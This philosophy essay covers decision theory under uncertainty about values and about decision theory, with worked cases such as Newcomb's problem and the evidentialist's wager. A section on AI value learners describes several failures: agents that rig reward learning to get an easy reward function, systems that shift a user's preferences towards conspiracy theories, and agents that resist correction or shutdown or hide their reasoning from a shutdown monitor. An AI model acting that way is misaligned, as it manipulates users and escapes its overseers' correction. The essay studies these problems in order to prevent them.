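Expected goodness accounts for this case. Suppose a rescuer has a credence of 0.95 that saving one friend is good to degree 10, and the same credence that saving both is good to degree 20, with each good to degree 0 otherwise. The expected values are 9.5 and 19. The rescuer can therefore be nearly certain that each rescue would be good and still want the second twice as much as the first.

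Lewis's proof and the drowning friends thus count against equating the strength of a desire with credence in one fixed proposition, not against taking expectations over values. Expected choiceworthiness coincides with such a credence only in the special case where every hypothesis has two levels. Even in that case, the proof doesn't refute it as a rule for choice. The rule gives building a score of 2/3 after the remark by Maya's colleague, and 1/2 once Maya has voted to build. This change violates invariance, but a rule for choosing doesn't need invariance, because after the vote she has nothing left to choose.

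The dispute also leaves open whether to take evidential or causal expectations over values. Broome's thesis has a form for each. Iris could paint a possibly valuable forest or mend a neighbour's fence, and the evidential form favours painting while the causal form favours mending the fence.

### What to hope for and what to choose

Lewis stated the desire-as-belief thesis in evidential terms, although he was a causal decision theorist. Hájek and Pettit explain that he used causal value to measure choiceworthiness, which should guide an agent's actions, and evidential value to measure desirability, which is how good it would be, by her lights, for something to be the case.

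On this division, an agent facing Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, although taking only one is more desirable. Williams makes this plausible by imagining that the agent wakes up the next day having forgotten what she did. If she cares only about money, it seems she should hope she took one box, because that would be much better news.

Byrne and Hájek object to separating desire from choice. As Williams puts the worry, the agent would desire, all things considered, to take one box and be fully able to do so, yet it would be rational for her to take both. He thinks causal decision theorists must either break a plausible link between desire and choice or deny what seems obvious about hope. He also mentions the suggestion that "desire" is ambiguous between a sense connected with hoping and a sense connected with acting.

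The division seems less strange once we see that the forgetful agent's hope that she took one box is a hope about what was in the opaque box. Her choice matters to that hope only as evidence of the contents. If she already knew the contents, she would hope that she had taken both boxes, whatever the opaque box held.

The same goes for values. Iris could reasonably hope to learn that she had painted the forest, because that would be evidence that the world contains something of great value. If she already knew whether the forest was valuable, she would hope to learn that she had helped her neighbour. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept evidential expectations over values as a measure of how good a piece of news is, without using them to make choices.

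## Whether a mixed treatment is stable

An agent who takes a causal expectation over one kind of uncertainty and an evidential expectation over the other may be able to rank her options at any given moment, but acting on the ranking can be harder. She might want to reverse a choice as soon as she learns she has made it, foresee that new information will make her abandon a plan, or even pay to stop herself from following her own rule. Philosophers devised tests for these problems to deal with uncertainty about facts, so the cases below that apply them to values are new.

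### Choices that undermine themselves

Lena must give a grant to either a hospice or a school. Each is better by 1 unit on one of her two value hypotheses:

| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the hospice | 1 | 0 |
| Fund the school | 0 | 1 |

She has learned that, nine times out of ten, she leans towards one side on such questions because she has overlooked the value that matters more. So her credence is 0.9 in v₂ when she leans towards the hospice, and 0.9 in v₁ when she leans towards the school. This is true of every leaning, even one she reached by correcting an earlier one.

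Suppose she holds her credences about values fixed when she compares the options. If p is her current credence in v₁, the hospice scores p and the school scores 1 − p. When she leans towards the hospice, p falls to 0.1, and the school scores 0.9 to the hospice's 0.1. She then leans towards the school, which raises p to 0.9 and puts the hospice ahead by the same margin, so she could go on revising for ever.

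Gibbard and Harper raised the same problem about facts with a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A man in Damascus has an appointment with Death at midnight, and he will survive if he is not at the appointed place. He can stay or go to Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where he will be, so whichever city he chooses, he has evidence that he would be safer in the other.

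Richard Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act still has the highest expected value by the credences the agent would have after deciding on it. Neither of Lena's options is ratifiable if she holds values fixed. Whether this is a fault in her choice depends on one's view of regret. Joyce (2009) distinguishes two principles. Under the strong one, an agent cannot rationally choose an option she knows she will regret choosing. Under the weak one, this holds only if she has an alternative she wouldn't regret. Lena knows she will regret either option, so only the strong principle forbids them.

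Ratifiability is more useful when only some of the options undermine themselves. Iris, who can paint a possibly valuable forest or help a neighbour, prefers painting if she weights values evidentially. But if she decided to paint, her credences would change, and by those new credences helping scores 11 and painting 9. Painting is therefore not ratifiable. Helping is, so an evidential decision theorist who insisted on ratifiable decisions would tell her to help. Jeffrey introduced the requirement to make evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory does, though he later conceded that it doesn't always make the two theories agree.

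In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood argues against making ratifiability a general requirement. In a case he takes from Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0. She is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press it. If her credence that she is a psychopath is below 0.1, pressing has the higher causal expectation. But if she decides to press, not pressing looks better, and if she decides not to press, pressing looks better, so neither option is ratifiable. Wedgwood still thinks it is plainly rational not to press.

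In a version about values, suppose that publicly shaming a wrongdoer is worth 10 on one hypothesis and −90 on another, which gives his dignity great weight, and that only people who are blind to the value of dignity ever shame anyone. Someone who is fairly sure that dignity has little value, and who holds that credence fixed, should shame him. But if she did, that would show that she was probably wrong about dignity. This is the most troubling kind of case for holding such credences fixed, because she would be taking a serious moral risk, and her own act would be evidence that the risk is greater than she thought.

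#### Deliberating until the scores are equal

Brian Skyrms and Ellery Eells studied agents who revise their credences about their own acts as they deliberate. Let x be Lena's credence that she will fund the hospice, and suppose that her credence in v₁ moves with it:

p = 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x

The hospice's lead over the school is 2p − 1, or 0.8 − 1.6x. If x is 0.9, the hospice is behind by 0.64, so she should become less inclined to fund it. If she changes x by half the difference in scores each time, x goes from 0.9 to 0.58 and then to about 0.52. It settles at 0.5, a deliberational equilibrium where both options score 0.5. Larger corrections can overshoot this point, and all-or-nothing corrections never reach it.

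Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both hold that rational deliberation sometimes ends in a probability distribution over the options. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce replies to Egan that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to make a binding choice before they have processed all their information about what their acts would cause. At Lena's equilibrium, the theory no longer favours either option, but she may still regret whichever one she picks. Arntzenius counts this regret against the option's rationality, while Joyce does not. Wedgwood and Arif Ahmed object that deliberation should settle on an option.

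The objection has more force in the button case. If pressing makes the agent certain that she is a psychopath and not pressing makes her certain that she isn't, the equilibrium is a 10% credence that she will press. Pressing and not pressing score the same there, so the equilibrium still doesn't explain why she shouldn't press.

Lena could also toss a coin. The man in Damascus has a ratifiable option if he can let a coin decide and Death can't predict how it will land. Lena's position is better. If her leanings are her only evidence about values, an act chosen by coin gives her no new evidence, so her credence in v₁ stays at 0.5 and she has no reason to regret the result.

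Gallow and David Barnett propose that ratifiability comes in degrees. With two options, A's degree is the expected value of A minus that of B, both calculated assuming that the agent chooses A. Pressing the button scores −90 − 0 = −90, and not pressing scores 0 − 10 = −10, so not pressing is better. Adding a constant to every value on one hypothesis doesn't change either option's degree, so to use this rule, someone unsure about values needs comparable units of value across hypotheses but not comparable levels. The rule also never ranks an option that is worse on every hypothesis above the other. For Iris, painting scores 9 − 11 = −2 and helping scores 3 − 1 = 2, so helping is better. The rule therefore lets an act count as evidence about values without the worst results of evidential weighting. Jack Spencer objects that it sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact choose and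 that has better prospects than all the others, given the information that choosing it provides.

Whether evidential weighting makes Lena's choice stable depends on what counts as evidence. If her leanings are the evidence, she takes each one into account before she acts, so she revises as often as an agent who holds values fixed. If only the final act is evidence, evidential weighting gives both options 0.1 however she leans, so nothing prompts her to revise. On that second assumption, an agent who is evidential only for facts has stable scores in Damascus but not when she awards the grant, and the reverse is true of an agent who is evidential only for values. In these cases, any instability comes from the causal half of the agent's rule, and mixing the two kinds of expectation adds none.

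### Plans that new information would overturn

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He states this precisely as a principle called Desire Reflection, and argues that standard evidential decision theory violates it while standard causal decision theory does not.

Newcomb's problem illustrates his point. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, adds a demon who threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. An evidential decision theorist should pay. She knows that she would take both boxes if she saw the contents, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a 95% reliable predictor, she expects £850,000 if she pays and takes only the opaque box, and about £51,000 if she looks and takes both.

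Iris could be in the same position about values. Just before she chooses, a sage offers to tell her which value hypothesis is correct. She knows she will help her neighbour whatever the sage says, because helping is better on both hypotheses. Listening and then helping has an expected value of 7, if listening is no evidence about values and neither is helping once she knows the answer. Painting without listening has an evidential value of 9, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2 units of good to avoid hearing the answer. An agent who holds values fixed assigns 7 to helping with or without the sage's answer, and has no reason to avoid hearing it.

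The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that a principle of this kind follows from a more familiar one about belief. If so, it would be surprising if evidential theory violated it. In the post's version, an agent's desire for A, conditional on her later desire for A having strength x, should be x. Iris satisfies this. Conditional on learning v₁, she values painting at 10 and helping at 12, just as she will if she learns it. Yet before learning anything, she prefers painting, because she gives v₁ more weight when she considers painting. An agent can therefore satisfy the conditional principle and still know that she would abandon her plan whatever she learned.

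An agent who is evidential only for facts would gladly listen to the sage but would pay the demon to keep the box closed. These preferences are coherent, but they bring back the problem of telling the two kinds of doubt apart. If Iris can't tell which kind she has, she won't know whether to welcome the answer or pay to avoid it.

### Whether the agent would bind herself

In the morning, Iris can commit herself to one of the afternoon's activities. She thinks she is equally likely to paint or help if she leaves the choice open. By evidential weighting, leaving it open is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6. How she ranks the commitments depends on what they would tell her about values:

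| | A commitment is as much evidence as the act | A commitment is no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to painting | 9 | 5 |
| Leave the choice open | 6 | 6 |
| Commit to helping | 3 | 7 |

The left-hand column applies if the moral sense that draws her to the forest would also guide her commitment. She should then give up as much as 3 units to make sure that she paints. The right-hand column applies if she feels that pull only when she is about to act, so that a decision over breakfast is no evidence about values. She should then give up as much as 1 unit to make sure that she helps. Under the same rule, she should paint when the afternoon comes. She would have the same reason to retrain herself to hold values fixed, if she could do so and if the decision to retrain was no evidence about values.

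Evidential weighting thus supports its own use in one case and undermines it in the other. If Iris holds values fixed, she ranks the three options as in the right-hand column in both cases, and she still prefers to help in the afternoon. She might pay for a commitment to guard against failing to follow her rule. If she were certain to follow it, leaving the choice open would also be worth 7, so she would pay nothing.

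An evidential agent can't be equally certain that she will follow her own rule. If Iris were sure she would paint no matter which values were correct, painting would tell her nothing about them. The case depends on her following whatever rule she accepts imperfectly, so it is less of a problem for an ideally rational agent than for a person.

Someone who uses causal expectations can also have reason to bind her future choices when she is uncertain about facts rather than values. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article explains that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem has reason to become disposed to take only one box. If she does this before the predictor makes his forecast, her disposition will cause him to put the million in the box. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend becoming someone who takes one box, while maintaining that taking one box is irrational when the time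 comes.

Nothing similar can happen with values if the correct ones don't depend on anything the agent does. Iris can't make the forest valuable by cultivating a disposition to paint, however early she starts. An agent who holds facts fixed may want to change her rule before a predictor examines her, but holding values fixed gives her no corresponding reason to change how she treats them. This difference favours holding values fixed, whatever one does about facts.

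It doesn't show that the agent should be evidential about facts. Suppose the predictor has already filled the boxes, and she can commit herself in a way that gives no evidence about their contents. She thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Leaving the choice open is worth $500,500 by the evidential figures, while committing to take both is worth $501,000. She should therefore pay up to $500 to stop herself from taking one box. An agent who is evidential only about facts avoids Iris's conflict between morning and afternoon but still has this second conflict.

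### Revealing values, changing opinions and changing values

Painting would give Iris evidence about which values were correct, but other acts would change her opinion without giving her any. Suppose a hypnotist could make her certain that the forest was valuable, but the hypnosis would reduce the value of the world by 1 unit. If she then helped her neighbour, she would value the world at 12 − 1 = 11. But being hypnotised is no evidence that v₁ is correct, so by her present credences the plan is worth 7 − 1 = 6, which is less than the 7 she would expect from helping without hypnosis. Causal and evidential expectations give the same result here. An agent who chooses the hypnosis makes the different mistake of evaluating an act by the opinions it will leave her with.

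An act can also change what someone values, as taking up the violin might. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article credits Anna Kusser and Wolfgang Spohn with showing that this too can make decisions unstable, because the option changes the utilities of its outcomes instead of their probabilities. If there are no independently correct values to discover, it isn't clear that the person's earlier or later values should settle the choice.

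London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, distinguish such transformations from what they call value refinement, in which someone works out more precisely what she already cares about. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so they can divide the orange and both benefit. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected value.

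The main condition is that the agent's present valuation of an option equals her expected valuation of it after reflection. Suppose she values one option at 6 and another at 5, and expects reflection to split the second into two versions worth 8 and 2, which she now thinks equally likely. Their average is still 5, as the condition requires, but she will be able to choose the version worth 8, so reflection raises the value of her best option from 6 to 8. The condition excludes the hypnotist, since Iris knows in advance which way he will move her valuation. Meeting the condition doesn't by itself show that an agent's values after reflection would be correct.

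### Artificial agents that learn their values

Researchers on artificial intelligence met these problems when they considered machines that would learn what to value while acting. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a design for such an agent. It has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it on its history of actions and observations. In the notation that later papers use, it gives each act a the score:

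Σ P(h given a) × Σ P(R given h) × R(h)

Here h is a complete history and R is a candidate reward function, which assigns a number to each history. The weight on each R depends on the history that the act leads to, including the act itself, so the formula has the same form as evidential weighting over values.

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains why the agent should use the weights it will have later. For example, suppose a drone must deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Delivering to the right place is worth 1, and asking where the customer is subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the drone evaluates the plan with its present, equal weights, either destination scores 0.5 even after it asks, so asking seems to gain nothing. The plan scores 0.9 if the drone uses the weights it will have after asking.

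This is sensible when the drone learns something. But the formula also rewards an agent for steering its learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Dewey noted that the agent can't do this if its probability distribution is well behaved. According to the post, however, this makes an agent safe only if we understand and trust the overall function it will use at the end. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) set out conditions under which the problem arises for some kinds of agent, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

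#### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of the problem. Its running example is a child who will learn whether to value being a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the probability of each reward function depends only on background facts about the environment, which the agent's history can reveal but not change. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will answer, asking either parent reveals which career is right. A process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change its expected final reward function, averaged over everything it might learn. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and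 the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 unit on both reward functions:

| | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher on both candidate reward functions, the banker's and the doctor's. But the agent assigns 9 to asking the mother, because it will then have the banker's function, and 1 to asking the father, because it will then have the doctor's. It therefore asks the mother.

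The arithmetic is the same as in Iris's choice to paint, and it also depends on levels. If we subtract 9 from every value on the banker's function, asking the mother scores 0 and asking the father scores 1, so the agent asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that a process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling of the reward functions, such as this kind of shift, would lead the agent to choose a policy that is certain to do worse on all of them.

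The weights change in Iris's case because her act is evidence about values she can't affect, and in the child's case because the act determines which reward function the learning process will select. Iris's problem can't arise in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because there the agent's choice of policy is independent of the environment. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process therefore treats values as a causal decision theorist would.

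An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it should try to win with whichever side it gets. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets rewarded for losing. Each function has a one-half chance of being selected whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

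Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where they could ask a parent which career to pursue or go straight to one. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor", but until the agent asked, it gave the banker and doctor reward functions equal weight. It learned to go for the banker's money without asking. It scored this result at 4.9, but the result was worth −0.1 under the doctor reward function. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and got 0.9.

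That second agent used a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour may write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. But the agent's designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

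#### Later work

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a case this theory leaves out, in which systems can change what their users want. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at 100 each time. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps. A system that uses only his initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. The paper compares eight objectives for such systems. Each one either allows influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour.

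Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the opposite problem, in which an agent resists correction because it would stop pursuing its present goal if that goal were changed. The proposal gives the agent a way to refuse updates to its goal without penalty, then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent did refuse. A small bonus for accepting updates breaks the tie between accepting and refusing. The agent considers only the score of its next action, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the future. In a grid experiment, the agent is meant to go straight to its target and accept a request to shut down, without first detouring to disable the signal. Hudson found that instructions based on this idea made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

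Hudson's method and the counterfactual envelope both evaluate acts as though a certain change to the goal would not happen. But Hudson's agent lets people revise its goal while it is running, which an uninfluenceable process can't easily allow. The agent will accept a mistaken revision as readily as a good one, so its stability depends on accepting updates as instructions, whether or not they are evidence about which values are correct.

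## Uncertainty between causal and evidential decision theory

An agent who has compared causal and evidential expectations may still be unsure which kind should guide her. She could treat this doubt like a doubt about values, by giving each decision theory some credence and averaging the values they assign to her options. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, proposes this rule and calls it Meta Decision Theory:

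Meta expected value of A = P(EDT) × EEV(A) + P(CDT) × CEV(A)

EDT and CDT are evidential and causal decision theory, and EEV(A) and CEV(A) are the evidential and causal expectations of A.

### How the verdict moves with the stakes

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong. A full opaque box is worth m, and the transparent box is worth b. On evidential theory, taking only the opaque box is better by m − b. On causal theory, taking both is better by b. Averaging therefore favours taking one box if the agent's credence in evidential theory is above b/m. MacAskill varies the contents of the boxes:

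| Opaque box, if full | Transparent box | Lead of one box on EDT | Lead of both boxes on CDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million lives | A stick of gum | Almost a million lives | A stick of gum | Almost none |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 | 50% |
| A million lives and a stick of gum | A million lives | A stick of gum | A million lives | Almost 100% |

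MacAskill thinks it is clearly a mistake to take both boxes in the first case or only the opaque box in the last, although the two theories disagree in the same way in all four cases. When the stakes are equal, he is hardly inclined to take only the opaque box. He starts to feel inclined to do so only when it might hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one. Someone who switches at that point chooses as if she had a credence of about 5% in evidential decision theory.

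His judgment also changes in the smoking case. Suppose the condition that gives people a taste for smoking also makes them burst into flames on their 35th birthday. A woman who has never much wanted to smoke wants a cigarette the day before she turns 35. MacAskill thinks she should refrain, even though smoking wouldn't cause the fire.

Perhaps people give these answers because they can't quite believe that the choice has no causal influence. MacAskill replies that his judgments about the boxes stay the same if ten thousand children's lives replace the stick of gum. These are one philosopher's intuitions, but *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for evidential decision theory.

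Robert Nozick had noticed the same pattern but proposed that both theories are partly right, with weights that measure their real force instead of the agent's credences. MacAskill objects that this leaves the weights unexplained. He also imagines someone who faces the first and last cases in the table at once. She should take one box from the first pair and both from the second, which is worse than the best option by only a stick of gum according to each theory. Neither theory recommends that combination, just as neither of Susan's value hypotheses recommends splitting her drug. On Nozick's view, the combination is right, and there is no sense in which she ought to do anything else.

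Two other cases support taking both theories into account, and neither requires comparing stakes between the theories. In each, a 99% reliable predictor may have put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the transparent box holds $980,000, evidential theory assigns an expected $990,000 to each option, while causal theory favours taking both boxes by $980,000. If the transparent box is empty, causal theory is indifferent, while evidential theory favours taking only the opaque box by $980,000. It seems clear that someone with credence in both theories should take both boxes in the first case and only the opaque box in the second, but neither theory alone supports both judgments.

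### The wager

MacAskill and colleagues use hedging to argue that altruists should usually follow evidential theory:

1. If much more is at stake on one decision theory than on another, and the agent's credences in them aren't too different, she should do what the high-stakes theory recommends.
2. An altruist cares about the good that other people achieve, wherever and whenever they live.
3. Many other agents probably reason much as she does and face similar choices. Her choice is evidence about theirs but doesn't cause them, so they raise the stakes on evidential theory and not on causal theory.
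4. So an altruist should usually follow evidential theory, even if she has much more credence in causal theory.

Their main example replaces money with doses of a cure, each of which saves one life:

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

With a 99% reliable predictor, the evidential expectation is 9.9 lives for taking one box and 1.1 for taking both, so one box is better by 8.8 lives. By the causal expectation, taking both is better by 1 life. If the agent has credence 0.01 in evidential theory and 0.99 in causal theory, the weighted advantage is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for both. She should take both boxes unless the evidential stakes are at least 11.25 times as large.

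Now add N other agents who face the same problem. Suppose that if she takes one box, each of them is one percentage point more likely to do so. Each then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the evidential lead. The two sides are equal when:

0.01 × (8.8 + 0.088N) = 0.99 × 1

This gives N = 1,025, and she should take one box if there are more agents than that. If the others were perfect copies of her, 11 would be enough. The same reasoning applies to other non-causal theories that count such correlations, like functional decision theory.

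### Whether the theories share a scale

The calculation assumes that a life counts equally on both theories. This assumption is easier to defend than most comparisons between moral theories, because causal and evidential decision theory disagree only about which probabilities to use. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give them the same value function. If no moral view supplies that function, they derive it from the agent's preferences, using a theorem by James Joyce that covers both theories. A shared function also settles how the two theories' levels of value compare, because adding a constant to it raises every option's score by the same amount on both.

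One might object that this unfairly favors evidential theory, just as setting the stakes of total and average utilitarianism equal in a one-person world lets the total view dominate in larger worlds. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the stakes can also be higher on causal theory. In their example, the transparent box holds $10,000 for charity and the opaque box may hold $20,000. The agent has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, faces amounts half as large and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin reduces the evidential advantage of taking only the opaque box from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal advantage of taking both boxes stays at $10,000. The causal advantage was already slightly larger without the twin, so ordinary Newcomb cases are enough to show that the stakes can be higher on causal theory.

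The objector could still rescale the theories to have equal influence. But a life would then be worth less if evidential decision theory were correct than if causal decision theory were, and it is hard to see why a theory about how to choose should affect what a life is worth.

An agent may also be unsure about values. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the shared function could then give each outcome its expected value across her value hypotheses. This keeps her credences about values fixed, even in the evidential calculation. Iris, who can paint a possibly valuable forest or help a neighbour, should then help on both decision theories. If the evidential calculation instead treated painting as evidence about values, painting would score 6 higher than helping on evidential theory, and helping would score 2 higher than painting on causal theory. If Iris hedged between the theories, she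 would then paint whenever her credence in evidential theory was above 25%, even though helping is better on every value hypothesis.

### Agents who cancel one another out

Some agents might tend to take both boxes when the altruist takes one. Others might choose as she does but have opposite values, like the evil twin. Both kinds reduce the evidential stakes, and enough of them would make evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes.

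MacAskill and colleagues answer that unless an agent has reason to think she is special, she should expect more agents to be like her than unlike her. They add that an exact balance between the two groups would be a striking coincidence. If the opposed agents were more numerous, the stakes would still be higher on evidential theory, so she should still follow it, which would then mean taking both boxes.

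The point about coincidence is weak, because the evidential stakes depend on the balance she expects, not the actual one. Suppose she thinks a surplus of a million similar agents and a surplus of a million opposed ones are equally likely. She is then certain that the two groups are unequal in size, but she expects the others to do the same amount of good whichever option she chooses, so the evidential lead is still 8.8 lives.

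The wager therefore depends on a reason to expect more agents like her. She herself is one agent with her values and way of reasoning. Creatures that evolved under similar pressures may also tend to agree that happiness is better than suffering. These are modest reasons, but she might not need a large surplus. Nick Bostrom estimates that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length. If all those people faced such choices, a net surplus of about one in ten trillion would be enough to provide the 1,025 agents in the example. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people will disagree about how many correlated agents there are and how strong the correlations are.

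### Tiny credences and infinite worlds

With so many potential agents, the wager can become fanatical. If 10¹⁶ others each had a 1% correlation with the altruist, the evidential lead would be about 880 trillion lives. A credence in evidential theory of just over one in a quadrillion would then be enough for her to take one box.

In an infinite universe, any credence above zero in evidential decision theory may be enough to favour taking one box. The universe might contain infinitely many copies of the altruist, and the total number of lives saved would then be infinite whether they took one box or both. MacAskill and colleagues compare the two options using a principle from Frank Arntzenius, which considers ever larger regions of space and time centred on the agent. One act is better than another if it has a higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the regions grow,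 the advantage of one-boxing under evidential theory grows without limit, while the advantage of two-boxing under causal theory does not, so one-boxing eventually has the higher expected value however small her credence in evidential theory. This holds for almost any exchange rate between the two theories.

A serious problem with the principle is that moving the same people to different places can change which act is better, even if no one's welfare changes. MacAskill and colleagues accept that every view about infinite value has grave problems. They conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

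These extreme results fall well outside the first premise, which covers only credences that aren't very different. The wager is more persuasive for someone with, say, 20% credence in evidential theory. She should take one box in the original example even without any other agents, since 0.2 × 8.8 is more than 0.8 × 1. If a full opaque box held only two doses, 317 agents with a 1% correlation would be enough to make her switch from two boxes to one.

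### Whether hedging presupposes one of the theories

The averaging rule uses the agent's credences in the two decision theories. She could hold these fixed when she compares options, as a causal theorist would, or let each option count as evidence about which theory is correct.

MacAskill describes an agent for whom this matters. She has 51% credence in evidential theory and thinks that what typical people do in Newcomb's problem is evidence about which theory is right. She also considers herself typical. Her credence in evidential theory would rise to 52% if she took one box and fall to 40% if she took both. The values are in millions of lives:

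| | Value on EDT | Value on CDT | Average with fixed credences | Average with credences given the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 3 | 1.98 | 2.2 |

The causal version of the averaging rule recommends taking one box, and the evidential version recommends taking both. People who follow the evidential version will foreseeably save fewer lives. Evidential theorists usually argue that people who follow causal theory foreseeably do worse in Newcomb's problem, so MacAskill thinks the case weakens that argument. He favours the causal version.

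The causal and evidential versions differ only when an act is evidence about decision theory itself, which is rare. When the evidential stakes are hundreds of times larger, a shift in credence of a few percentage points in either direction makes no difference. The wager therefore doesn't assume evidential theory, so someone who uses the causal version can accept it.

### The regress

The regress that Weatherson raised about moral theories arises here too. The agent might divide her credence between averaging and My Favourite Theory, and then be unsure which rule to use to choose between them. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for their argument that it has a solution.

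In his thesis, MacAskill replies that the charge of arbitrariness would rule out too much. If it is arbitrary to consider doubts about decision theories but not about the rules for handling those doubts, it is also arbitrary to consider only doubts about facts. He adds that the rules at some level will often lead to the same choice.

They don't always agree. In one of his examples, the agent is unsure whether to average values or their square roots:

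| | Averaging values (credence 18/23) | Averaging square roots (credence 5/23) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |

She needs a rule to combine these numbers, and she has the same doubt about which rule to use. If she averages them, B scores 20/23 and A scores 18/23. If she averages their square roots, A scores 18/23 and B scores 10/23. A's lead under the second rule (8/23) is four times B's lead under the first (2/23), so at the next level she faces the same table with A and B exchanged. The recommendation keeps alternating at every higher level. MacAskill concludes that in such cases there is no fact about which option is most rational.

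Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* discusses a more hopeful result by Philip Trammell, who proved that the disagreement eventually disappears under conditions that include the following two. Every rule must score options on a shared numerical scale, and an option's score must lie strictly between the lowest and highest scores it received at the level below, if those differ. My Favourite Theory violates the second condition because it adopts one theory's score unchanged, so an agent with some credence in it has no guarantee that the disagreement will ever disappear.

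Tarsney proposes stopping the regress with one rule that applies to everyone, including people who doubt it. Like Weatherson, he thinks every theory must do this at some point. For illustration, he adopts the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. This rule takes account of an agent's doubts about her objective reasons, such as whether animals matter, but not her doubts about what rationality requires.

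This solution creates a problem for the wager. The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory seems to be about what rationality requires. If so, an agent's doubts about which theory is correct shouldn't affect her choice. She should follow the correct one even if she can't tell which it is.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating some of these doubts as moral. Utilitarianism combined with evidential theory and utilitarianism combined with causal theory could count as two moral theories, and an agent could hedge between them as she does between other moral theories. They admit that this won't work in every case. The suggestion also fits poorly with Tarsney's solution, because he counts a norm as objective only if it depends on something besides the agent's beliefs and evidence, but causal and evidential expectations both depend on her credences. Defenders of the wager would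 need another way to stop the regress, or a reason to let doubts about rationality count when doubts about the averaging rule do not.
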